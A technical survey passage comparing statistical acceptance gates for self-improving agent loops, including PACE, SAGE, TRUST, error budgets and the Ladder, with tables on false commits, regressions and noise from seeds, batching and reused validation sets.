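ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using the 40 validation and 120 audit problems described earlier. A separate language model proposed one change to the system prompt in each round. A kept change counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction, so one large improvement was available among many useless edits. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs after the ±.

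| Model | Gate | Changes kept per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE kept only the one real improvement in every run. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate (1,712 against 2,080 for the 1.5B model) because it could stop early. The 20-point lead with the 3B model may be chance, given how much the greedy runs varied. A fixed-size paired test matched PACE's accuracy, since a gain this large is hard to miss. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points with no false commits. The greedy gate gained all 18, but 17% of its commits were harmful.

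The other experiment had no large improvement to find. The models gave slightly different answers each time, as deployed agents usually do. The results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Changes kept per run, greedy | False, greedy | Change in accuracy, greedy (points) | Changes kept per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

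The greedy gate kept changing the prompt for no benefit, but it is less certain that the changes did harm. The 1.5B model's loss varied by seven points from run to run, and the 3B model lost nothing although every kept change counted as false. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs, but it did not recur when they repeated the experiment with a plan fixed in advance. In the repeat, greedy loops with 16 validation tasks ended only 0.6 points below where they started on Banking77, which is within the noise, while their validation scores rose by 12.5 points.

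PACE's guarantee covers a single decision, not a whole run. If a loop tests 30 worthless candidates, the gate may keep up to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 11 for the greedy gate in the opening example. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was not chosen for lucky results on the tasks used to test it. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test breaks this assumption. Reusing the same tasks in every round also breaks it.

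### Counting what a change breaks

A change that fixes six tasks and breaks five raises the score, and so does one that fixes a single task and breaks none. A greedy gate sees the same gain in both cases. *SAGE* counts wins, w, and regressions, ℓ, separately and accepts a change only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is the weight of a regression and is at least 1
- the paired test gives a p-value below α
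- regressions make up no more than a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solved

The weight also makes the test stricter. With λ = 1, the null hypothesis is that a discordant pair is a win at most half the time. With λ = 2, breaking a task costs twice as much as fixing one earns, so a change breaks even only if two-thirds of discordant pairs are wins. In general:

p = probability of at least w wins in w + ℓ pairs, if each is a win with probability λ / (1 + λ)

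The p-value has to include the probability of exactly w wins as well as the probability of more than w. Otherwise, eight wins out of eight would have a p-value of zero, because more than eight wins is impossible.

With λ = 1, eight wins and no losses give p = 1/256, or 0.4%, and the change passes. Five wins and three losses give 93/256, the same 36% as in the opening example, and the change fails. Nine wins and one loss pass with λ = 1 (p = 1.1%) but fail with λ = 2 (p = 10.4%). The cap can also block a change with a good record. If the incumbent solved 25 tasks and τ is 5%, the gate allows one regression but not two, however many wins the change has.

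The study compared this gate with the greedy gate of SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's written skills. Both gates received the same number of proposed edits. The comparison covered 20 settings, testing each of four language models on five benchmarks. The regression rate in the table is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit broke, and each range covers the four models.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, *SAGE* | Average rise in final score (points) |
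|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 |
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 |

The regression rate fell in 19 settings and stayed the same in one. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, it fell from 36.5% to 0%, and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. A regression rate of zero is weak evidence on its own, because a gate that rejects every change would also have one. The final scores are better evidence, and they were higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Counting wins and regressions without the significance test produced 6.2 of those points, and adding the test produced the other 2.5.

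*SAGE* attributes the gains to preventing regressions, and says they are largest where the greedy gate lets through the most regressions. The results on LiveMath and OfficeQA fit that explanation, but those on two other benchmarks don't. On SpreadsheetBench, the new gate eliminated a substantial regression rate for little benefit, and on SearchQA, scores rose by six points even though there were few regressions to prevent. The study gives a single score for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much these differences between benchmarks mean. Like PACE, the test limits errors only within a single comparison.

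### When a stricter gate does worse

Gates that reject lucky changes also reject some good ones, and over a whole run the harm can outweigh the benefit. Hu and Tang compared four gates in complete runs, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and gate. None of the stricter gates reliably beat the greedy one. On TREC, runs that used a paired test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points below greedy runs for a 1.5B model and 12.3 points below for a 7B model. Runs that chose a candidate on half of the validation set and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy runs on average, a difference that could be chance. The comparison did not include PACE.

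This is partly because the greedy gate automatically gets stricter after it accepts a change. With 16 validation tasks, validation scores overstated the gains from changes accepted in the first round by an average of 9.1 points. The average was 5.2 points for changes that had to beat an already selected incumbent, probably because luck had also inflated the incumbent's score, making it harder to beat.

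The rest depends on what the proposer offers. If μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, and s and e are the spread and measurement error from before, then the gate that gains most in a single round accepts a change when:

measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

If the average proposal is neutral, the threshold is zero and the greedy gate is the best choice. Suppose instead that the average proposal loses two points, with a spread of eight points across proposals. With an error of seven points, the threshold is only about 1.5 points, less than one task in 40. This case resembles the start of a TREC run, when the instruction is a single sentence and there are large gains to find. In ZayxShawn's second experiment there were no gains to find, so any accepted change was probably a mistake. *SAGE* worked with skill documents that already contained useful material, which an edit could easily break.

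A larger validation set improved the TREC runs more than a stricter gate did. Going from 16 tasks to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5B model, but it took sixteen times as much evaluation and made no clear difference on school mathematics problems. A small audit that scores the first and last versions on 64 fresh tasks adds only a tenth to the evaluation done by a loop with 16 validation tasks, and it cuts the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is accurate enough to detect a false gain of 15 points, but not one of three.

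### Noise that comes from the run

An unchanged system can seem to gain and lose abilities. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-8B model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with the model set to always pick the most likely next token. In the second run, it solved six problems it had failed the first time and failed nine it had solved. Most of these flips came from batching, in which a server processes many requests together and so makes slightly different rounding errors. Sending the requests one at a time cut the flips in a similar test from 16 to four. If the two runs had come in the other order, a greedy gate would have counted nine wins and six losses and accepted an identical model as an improvement.

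Training adds more noise. A *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the sampling error (3.4 points either way) of its 1,000-question benchmark. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which applies a self-improvement loop to detecting faked medical images, the best result was 87.0, but two repeats with new seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, which was no better than the average for a control that learned nothing.

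A paired test on tasks can't detect a lucky training run, because the candidate it produced really is better on many tasks. Adding more tasks only makes the result look more certain. This doesn't matter for a loop that keeps the trained model, since it keeps the lucky weights. But a loop like *autoresearch* keeps the training script and trains a new model from it in every round, so the improvement may not recur.

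Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, added a check for seed noise to a loop that develops control systems for spacecraft. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed changes to a training script. Before crediting any result, the researchers ran the original script with ten seeds to measure the standard deviation, σ, of its results. They then retrained the best candidates with fresh seeds and accepted a candidate only if its average beat the original by at least 2σ.

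Both of the loop's results passed easily. On a rendezvous task, the average final distance from the target fell from 4.04 metres to 0.10, a margin of 15σ. On a docking task, where a lower score is better, the score fell from 8.45 to 0.38, a margin of 5.2σ. But retraining changed which configuration came out best on both tasks. The original docking winner had scored 0.33 in its one run but averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds, while a larger network averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

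The 2σ rule is good at showing that the loop has made progress since the start, but it is less useful for judging individual late changes, because the noise can shrink as a system improves. On the rendezvous task, σ was 0.26 metres for the original script but only 0.007 for the final one. A gate based on the original σ would reject an improvement of a few centimetres even if it was repeatable. Avoiding this would require measuring the noise again for each new incumbent, which takes several more training runs.

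Jain and Linares also undid the accepted edits one at a time to find out which mattered. In the docking task, only the edits to the number of demonstrations and the length of training did. A version with just those two edits still beat the original by about five standard deviations. In the rendezvous task, four of the nine edits seemed to do nothing when undone individually, but undoing all four nearly doubled the error. So a loop can't safely discard every edit that looks like luck when tested alone.

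### The implementation lottery

Luck can also come from how the proposer writes the code, because a language model given the same idea twice will make different small choices. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 3,048 attempts to implement fixed ideas on 31 data-classification tasks. Programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point in accuracy, which is more than many late improvements add.

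They then took the program that scored best in development and tested it on new data against fresh implementations of the same idea. They did this for two kinds of coding agent, one with a tight limit on its calls and one that could read and edit files more freely.

| Agent | Gain over baseline, selected program | Gain over baseline, fresh implementations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
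| Limited | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) |
| Free | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

All figures are percentage points. The selected program's advantage held up on new data, so it was not just a lucky measurement. It was better than most programs that implement the same idea. A loop that keeps this code keeps the advantage. If the loop instead records that the idea works and has an agent write it again for another model, the gain should be smaller, and in the first row only about a fifth as large.

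The evidence for this is uneven. On a typical task the difference was only about 0.03 points, and a few tasks account for most of the average. Among the free agent's programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, removing one task cut the difference from 0.33 points to 0.01. The study's four main tests of whether writing several programs per idea leads to better choices of idea showed no clear effect.

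### Why luck matters more late in a run

Large gains tend to come early, as they did in the ten-week architecture search described above. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found the same pattern in the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. It reports that 70% of changes in the first two rounds improved the score, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, only 43% did, and the average improvement was 0.3%.

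The late figures look a lot like noise. If every late change were worthless and a program's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.27%, just under half of the changes would still appear to improve the score, by an average of 0.3%. A gain of 3.6% would stand out clearly against the same noise.

Some changes must have had real effects, even late in the process. Ji and Ding asked language models to predict which of two proposed changes had done better, without seeing the results. For decisions made after at least three successful changes, the models were right 57% of the time when they gave a verdict. That rose to 83.5% when they could also see the outcomes of similar earlier attempts, which would not be possible if the differences were pure noise.

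As the remaining gains get smaller, the best threshold rises. If proposals lose one point on average and vary by only two, the formula above gives a threshold of about 12 points with 40 tasks, or five more wins than losses. A greedy gate that worked well in the first few rounds will then keep mostly lucky changes. Raising the threshold alone would reject nearly everything, including the real gains, so the loop also has to measure more precisely. With run-to-run noise of 0.27%, a true gain of 0.3% reaches two standard errors only after seven runs each of the incumbent and the candidate.

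## Can the errors of a whole run be kept within a limit?

The 5% limit of ZayxShawn's PACE gate covers only a single decision on fresh tasks. If a loop tests 30 worthless candidates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes. Most loops also reuse the same tasks in every round. A limit on the errors of a whole run has to account for both the repeated decisions and the reused tasks.

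### How a reused validation set misleads

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* includes a stress test of reusing validation questions. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A greedy gate scored every change on the same 20 validation questions, and the proposer learned from the results. After ten rounds, the validation score had risen by 24.4 percentage points on average. The score on 100 test questions rose by 5.1 points in the first round, then fell to about two points below its starting level.

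One accepted change shows how this happened. The agent had failed a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so the proposer stored that question and its correct answer in the agent's memory. The agent got the question right the next time. But it also retrieved this memory for a test question about a Korean band's first album, because both questions contained the word "album". The retrieval changed which paragraphs the agent saw, leaving out one it needed. Across the test set, 13 answers got worse and none improved.

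Hiding the questions from the proposer would prevent this kind of copying, but scores alone still reveal something about the answers. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports only each submission's score. A participant who knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The participant reverses the answers in the low-scoring sets, then combines all the sets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined answers would score about 60%, although they would still get only half of any new questions right. With 400 submissions, the score would be about 69%.

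A keep-or-revert loop can do the same by accident, because it keeps whatever scored well and builds the next candidate on it.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which limits how much each answer reveals about the protected data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, appears in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. For each question, such as a candidate's average score, it computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

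The method can handle a limited number of bad hypotheses. A question counts toward this limit only when the training data misled the user, so a careful user can ask many questions. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the limit grows only with the square of the holdout's size, so halving the holdout cuts it to a quarter.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning contests, where participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Let Rₜ be the error that the leaderboard shows after submission t, and η a fixed step size. Then:

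Rₜ = the new error, rounded to a multiple of η, if the new error is below Rₜ₋₁ − η

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ otherwise

With a step of 0.05 and a displayed error of 0.30, a participant who submits an entry with an error of 0.27 sees 0.30 again. An entry with an error of 0.24 lowers the display to 0.25. Since the error can't fall below zero, the display can change only about 20 times, however many entries the participant submits. The proof depends on this limit, because it means a participant's whole history of feedback can be written as a short list of when the display changed and to what. The feedback can therefore influence later submissions in relatively few ways.

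On an ordinary leaderboard such as Kaggle's, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test items. If k rises from 100 to 10,000, the possible error on the ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the limit on the Ladder's error grows by about a quarter.

Applied to a loop, the Ladder keeps a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a fixed margin, and the proposer gets no information about a rejected candidate's score. Most loops give the proposer far more information. The Ladder's guarantee no longer applies if the proposer reads which tasks a rejected candidate failed.

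The guarantee is also weak for small validation sets, because it has to cover the worst possible participant. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a 30-round loop with a five-point step would need about 8,800 tasks to be 95% certain that the displayed error is within 15 points of the best true error so far. In practice, the Ladder does much better than this guarantee. Under an attack designed to maximize bias, its error stayed small while the error of Kaggle's method grew quickly. On real entries to a Kaggle contest, the two leaderboards were very similar because the participants had hardly overfitted.

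*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but finds that a participant with M accounts multiplies the number of test items needed by about M. Several agents that share a validation set, keep separate incumbents and exchange results are in the same position.

### An error budget for the whole run

The Ladder keeps a reported score close to the truth. It doesn't limit the chance of a false commit, and for that a loop needs an *error budget*, a total allowance for wrong acceptances that it shares out over all its decisions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply such a budget to self-modification. As the name suggests, they replace Schmidhuber's proof that a rewrite is useful with statistical evidence that it is. In the version they revised in 2026, the total budget is usually 0.05, and test number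 k gets the error level:

αₖ = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

Test k gets a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], so the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.0042. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the levels are added up. After n tests, the total is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below 0.05, so the number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance.

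The proof has two steps. First, each test accepts a worthless candidate with probability at most αₖ, whatever has happened before. Second, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that the run ever makes a false commit is at most 0.05. The second step doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because every acceptance changes what the proposer tries next. If the run makes no false commit, every accepted change is a real improvement, and true performance never falls during the run.

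The first step depends on how the loop is run. The candidate and its error level must be final before the system collects the evidence. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share of the allowed error, and restarting the program must not reset the count. No candidate may alter the code that does the testing.

Each test must also use new evidence. Wu and colleagues show that this evidence can be a fresh random draw of tasks from one fixed pool, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. A loop can still learn the pool's peculiarities and improve on its tasks without improving on any others.

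They tested the procedure on two proposed changes to an image classifier. The first lowered the learning rate and raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws, so the gate kept it. The second had seemed 0.4 points better in development, but in the gate's test it was right where its parent was wrong on 401 draws and wrong where its parent was right on 405, so the gate rejected it. An audit on 12,804 other images confirmed a gain of 12 points for the first change and found the second only 0.04 points better than its parent. An ordinary test at the 5% level would have made the same two decisions.

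### What the budget bought

The larger experiments compare the budget with simpler rules. In one, a program estimates the area under 36 curves by cutting each into intervals. Each proposal changes the number of intervals. A quick screen on eight tasks drops candidates that don't look better, and the stricter gates then test the rest. The table shows the averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

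| Gate | Runs with a false commit | Final share of tasks solved | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Error budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The error budget eliminated the observed false commits, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations as the screen and improved the final result by only about two points. Separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. When the researchers required more accurate answers, the screen alone also made no false commits, and all three working gates ended with equal results.

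A simulation with known effects shows the possible drawbacks of the budget. Candidate changes were good, useless or harmful, and the best improved performance by either 0.25 or 0.10 on an arbitrary scale.

| Best available change | Gate | Runs with a false commit | Good changes kept per run | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Separate 5% tests | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
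| 0.10 | Separate 5% tests | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

When the available improvements were small, the budget eliminated three-quarters of the progress. It prevented very little damage, because nearly all the false commits it avoided were changes with no effect. With separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. A useless change still has drawbacks, such as extra code to maintain, but few users would give up most of their gains to avoid it.

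### Why late improvements stop passing

Each test gets a smaller share of the budget than the last, so later candidates need stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues calculated how this affects a candidate that wins 55% of discordant pairs when the gate can use at most 512 pairs. The table lists the required evidence as the wealth an e-process must reach, which is 20 in PACE.

| Test | Error level | Evidence required | Chance of acceptance | Highest chance with any test |
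|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% test | 0.05 | 20 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st in the budget | 0.025 | 40 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 32,800 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the tenth test, the chance of accepting this real improvement has fallen from 28.7% to 4.6%. Part of the problem is that the gate bets a fifth of its wealth on each pair, which is slightly too much for a candidate that wins 55% of them. A better test could be about three times as likely to accept the candidate (last column), but even the best possible test would reject it about 85% of the time with 512 pairs at that error level.

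If the evidence available for each test stays limited, the loop eventually stops accepting changes. Suppose each test has only ten discordant pairs. A worthless candidate wins all ten with a probability of 1/1,024, or 0.00098. From the seventh test on, the error level is below that figure, so even a candidate that wins all ten can't be accepted.

Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. If no result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless candidate, then a real improvement passes test k with probability at most C × αₖ. Over an endless run, these probabilities add up to at most 0.05 × C expected acceptances, which is finite. This limit is of little use for predicting when acceptances stop, because with 512 pairs C can be as large as 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits. The proof also doesn't apply if the loop can gather more evidence as it goes.

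The number of pairs needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the required evidence, so later tests need fewer extra pairs than one might expect from the table. The fortieth test needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as the first, and the thousandth about 4.6 times as many. This is feasible for a loop that can easily generate new tasks, but not for one with 40 tasks and no way to get more.

### TRUST and the false evolution rate

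A long run might tolerate a few mistakes as long as most accepted changes are sound. TRUST, the gate introduced in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limits the share of acceptances that are seriously wrong. An acceptance counts as wrong if the change lowers true performance by at least a non-inferiority margin, ε. If a run accepts R changes and F of them are wrong, then:

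false evolution rate = average over runs of F / R (or zero if R = 0)

The experiments set the limit on this rate at 0.30 and the margin at ten percentage points. Before each test, TRUST decides how much of its remaining budget to spend. With Bₜ for the remaining budget, ρₜ for the fraction to spend and Rₜ₋₁ for the number of changes accepted so far:

αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1), up to a fixed maximum

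Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − αₜ / (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

By default, the loop spreads its budget evenly over the remaining rounds. In the first of 30 rounds, ρ is 1/30, B is 0.30 and nothing has been accepted, so the error level is 0.30/30 = 0.01. The candidate therefore needs evidence of 1/0.01 = 100. The test uses 0.01 of the budget whether or not the candidate passes, which leaves 0.29 for the other 29 rounds. After one acceptance, the error level doubles to 0.02 and the required evidence falls to 50, but the test still uses 0.01.

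This relaxation is legitimate because the limit applies to the share of accepted changes that are wrong. If a run has accepted four changes and the fifth is wrong, that mistake makes up at most a fifth of all acceptances. Wu and colleagues' budget can't be relaxed this way, because any false commit breaks its guarantee, however many good changes came before.

A language model can also raise or lower ρ after reading the proposed change and the history of the run. Bad advice from the model can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the error level before testing the candidate. The researchers compared runs with and without the model's advice in only one setting. The final score was 44.9% with the advice and 43.8% without it, a difference well within the noise.

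TRUST accumulates evidence by betting, as PACE does, but it bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least ten points worse than the incumbent. It averages four bet sizes. With a bet of half the wealth, for example, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.61, a loss by 0.5 and a tie by 1.06. Ties count in the candidate's favour because a candidate that was ten points worse would lose more often than it won. An exact copy of the incumbent that tied on all 40 tasks would reach a wealth of 8.7 with this bet.

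### The correction for reused tasks

TRUST draws 40 tasks in each round from a pool of 200, so later rounds mostly use tasks that have already influenced the proposer. To allow for this, it makes the bets less favourable to the candidate. The formula for each task is:

multiplier = 1 + η × (Y − u) / u, where u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

Y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and η is the fraction of the wealth at stake. ζ is the chance that the next task has been used before, and β is an allowance for how much reuse inflates the result. With β at 0.01, as in the experiments, a win on a task that is certain to be a repeat multiplies the wealth by 1.59 instead of 1.61, and a tie multiplies it by 1.04 instead of 1.06.

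An allowance of 0.01 on this scale equals two percentage points in the difference between the scores. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than the allowance, and the researchers don't offer a way to calculate the right allowance from data. In their stress test, memorising one answer raised the score on the 20 validation questions by five points. A larger allowance is safer but blocks good changes. On HotpotQA, raising the allowance β from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gain from 11.6 points to 2.8.

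### TRUST against the greedy gate

The researchers compared gates on three benchmarks with two language models, in five runs of 30 rounds each. DROP tests reading comprehension that involves calculation, and APPS tests programming. The table shows gains, in percentage points, on 300 test tasks, with the standard error after the ±. The last two columns give the share of accepted changes that failed to raise the test score. This count is stricter than the false evolution rate because it includes small losses and ties.

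| Benchmark and model | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE | Gain, TRUST | Not improvements, greedy | Not improvements, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4 | 7.9 ± 0.6 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | 11.6 ± 1.3 | 65% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8 | 20.7 ± 2.5 | 26.4 ± 1.6 | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 45% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 29.7 ± 0.6 | 31.5 ± 1.4 | 35% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8 | 15.2 ± 2.2 | 13.2 ± 3.8 | 17.2 ± 1.5 | 37% | 0% |
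| APPS, DeepSeek-V4 | 33.9 ± 2.7 | 28.7 ± 2.7 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 41% | 0% |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8 | 28.0 ± 0.3 | 26.2 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 0.1 | 50% | 7% |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes, but its average gain was only 1.2 points higher than the greedy gate's (24.8 against 23.6). It was clearly ahead on HotpotQA. The greedy gate finished ahead on DROP with DeepSeek and on APPS with Qwen, and the other two differences are too small to mean much. The greedy gate came close on average because it accepted many more of the real improvements. On DROP with DeepSeek, it accepted 60% of them, while TRUST accepted 12%.

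TRUST's clearer advantage is stability. The largest drop from a peak during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 points with TRUST. Stability matters more for an agent that people use while it is changing than for an overnight run where only the final version counts.

The starting agents also had deliberate weaknesses. On HotpotQA, for example, the initial instructions told the agent to pick the first title it saw and ignore the rest. Removing such a fault produces a gain large enough to pass a strict gate, as in ZayxShawn's experiment with a planted instruction. Gains of that size would be rarer in an agent that people have already tuned.

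The comparison included two gates based on the original version of Statistical Gödel Machines. One accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes across all 30 of its runs, even with a total error budget of 0.5. These results reflect the statistical bounds the gates used more than error budgets in general. Under the standard Hoeffding formula, which the second gate used, a candidate tested on 40 tasks needs a lead of about 32 points to pass the first test and 52 points to pass the thirtieth. The comparison did not include the betting test from Wu and colleagues' revised version.

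### What TRUST's guarantee allows

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. With a ten-point margin, a change that loses nine points doesn't count as wrong, so the guarantee still allows bio-creep. Ten such changes could take an agent from 95% to 5% while the false evolution rate stayed at zero.

TRUST's margin is wide enough to include a drop of about eight points, which most users would consider a serious regression. The harmful stopping rule mentioned earlier, which the greedy gate accepted in a run on APPS, caused a drop of that size. It told the agent to stop once its program passed the first example in the problem. The rule improved the results on four validation tasks and worsened them on two, but on the 300 test problems the average share of tests passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

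The 30% limit is also an average over runs, so a gate would satisfy it even if three runs in ten accepted only seriously harmful changes, as long as the other seven accepted only good ones.

A smaller margin would make the guarantee more meaningful, but the gate would accept less. The researchers varied the margin on HotpotQA with DeepSeek:

| Margin (points) | Gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Largest fall from a peak (points) |
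|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | none accepted | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.3 |

With no margin for loss, TRUST accepted no changes in five runs. PACE also tolerates no loss, and it gained 10.2 points in the same setting, but its evidence threshold is only 20 and it makes no correction for reuse. With 40 tasks per round, TRUST can accept changes within its limit on the whole run's errors only by tolerating losses that PACE would test for. A second check against the original version, or against every accepted version as in Feng and colleagues' policies, would limit how far those losses could add up, but the TRUST experiments did not include one.

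### When a change alters the tasks themselves

All these guarantees assume that the tasks come from the same source before and after a change. This assumption can fail for an agent in use. For instance, if an edit makes a coding agent more capable, its users may start to give it harder problems.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to allow for this. His gate, SGM-CS, builds on Statistical Gödel Machines and tests edits to an agent's prompts and working limits. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain. It then subtracts a penalty for the shift that the edit might cause:

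adjusted bound = lower bound on the gain − s × W

W is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and s is an estimate of how strongly a change in the agent affects its future tasks. The gate accepts the edit if the adjusted bound is no lower than a small negative tolerance. If the lower bound is 0.03, W is 0.08 and s is 0.25, the adjusted bound is 0.03 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.01 and the edit passes. A real gain also increases W, so the penalty grows with the improvement. If s is 1 or more, no gain is large enough to make the adjusted bound positive.

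SGM-CS also has an error budget that needs no fixed number of tests. With δ for the total budget, test k gets:

δₖ = δ / [3.39 × k × log²(k + 1)]

This schedule is less strict than Wu and colleagues' k(k + 1) rule for the first test and from about the fiftieth test on, but stricter in between. Sengupta points out that setting the constant to 2, the more obvious choice, would exceed the budget by 69%, and nothing in the loop's output would reveal the error.

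Sengupta acknowledges that the limit on errors has not been proved to hold when an agent proposes its own edits and changes its own tasks. The penalty is valid only if s is known, and SGM-CS's test for drifting conditions comes from work on changes that the agent did not cause. There is also little practical evidence. Sengupta's system solved four or five more of 52 coding tasks than a control, but he left SGM-CS out of those runs because it took too long.

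### A guaranteed amount of progress

A gate that rejects every change makes no false commits, so a run can stay within its error budget without making any progress. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also known as Safe Harness, attaches a minimum gain to every accepted change. It separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those it already handles. A candidate must pass one gate for its gains on the failed tasks and another for how much it changes results on the others.

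Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent fails. The candidate must contribute at least τ to overall performance through the failed tasks, and its results on the other tasks may change by at most δ on average. If those changes were all losses, they would cost (1 − Z)δ. Ignoring measurement error, the guaranteed gain is:

Δ = τ − (1 − Z)δ

For an agent that fails 30% of its tasks, with τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed gain is 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065. The full rule also subtracts the possible error in each estimate. If the failure rate, the contribution and the change on the other tasks could each be wrong by 0.01, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.047. The gate accepts the candidate only if the result is above zero.

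Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up. If the chances of a bad estimate over all rounds total at most 5%, the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of the Δs with a probability of at least 95%. Four updates with a Δ of 0.047 each would guarantee a total gain of about 19 percentage points. But measuring a 30% failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 8,000 tasks, and the system has to collect new reference data after every accepted update.

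The rule also limits how much improvement can be verified, because it counts the whole allowed change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss, even if the candidate made no mistakes there. An agent that already succeeds on 95% of its tasks has at most five points left to gain. If δ is 0.05, the possible loss is 4.75 points, so even a tiny measurement error makes further progress impossible to verify. A second rule in the same work uses the candidate's measured losses instead and can verify improvement beyond this limit, although smaller gains still require more data.

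The theory doesn't guarantee that there will be further improvements to accept. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which the first update is a real improvement and is correctly accepted, but the updated agent can no longer generate any change that would qualify.

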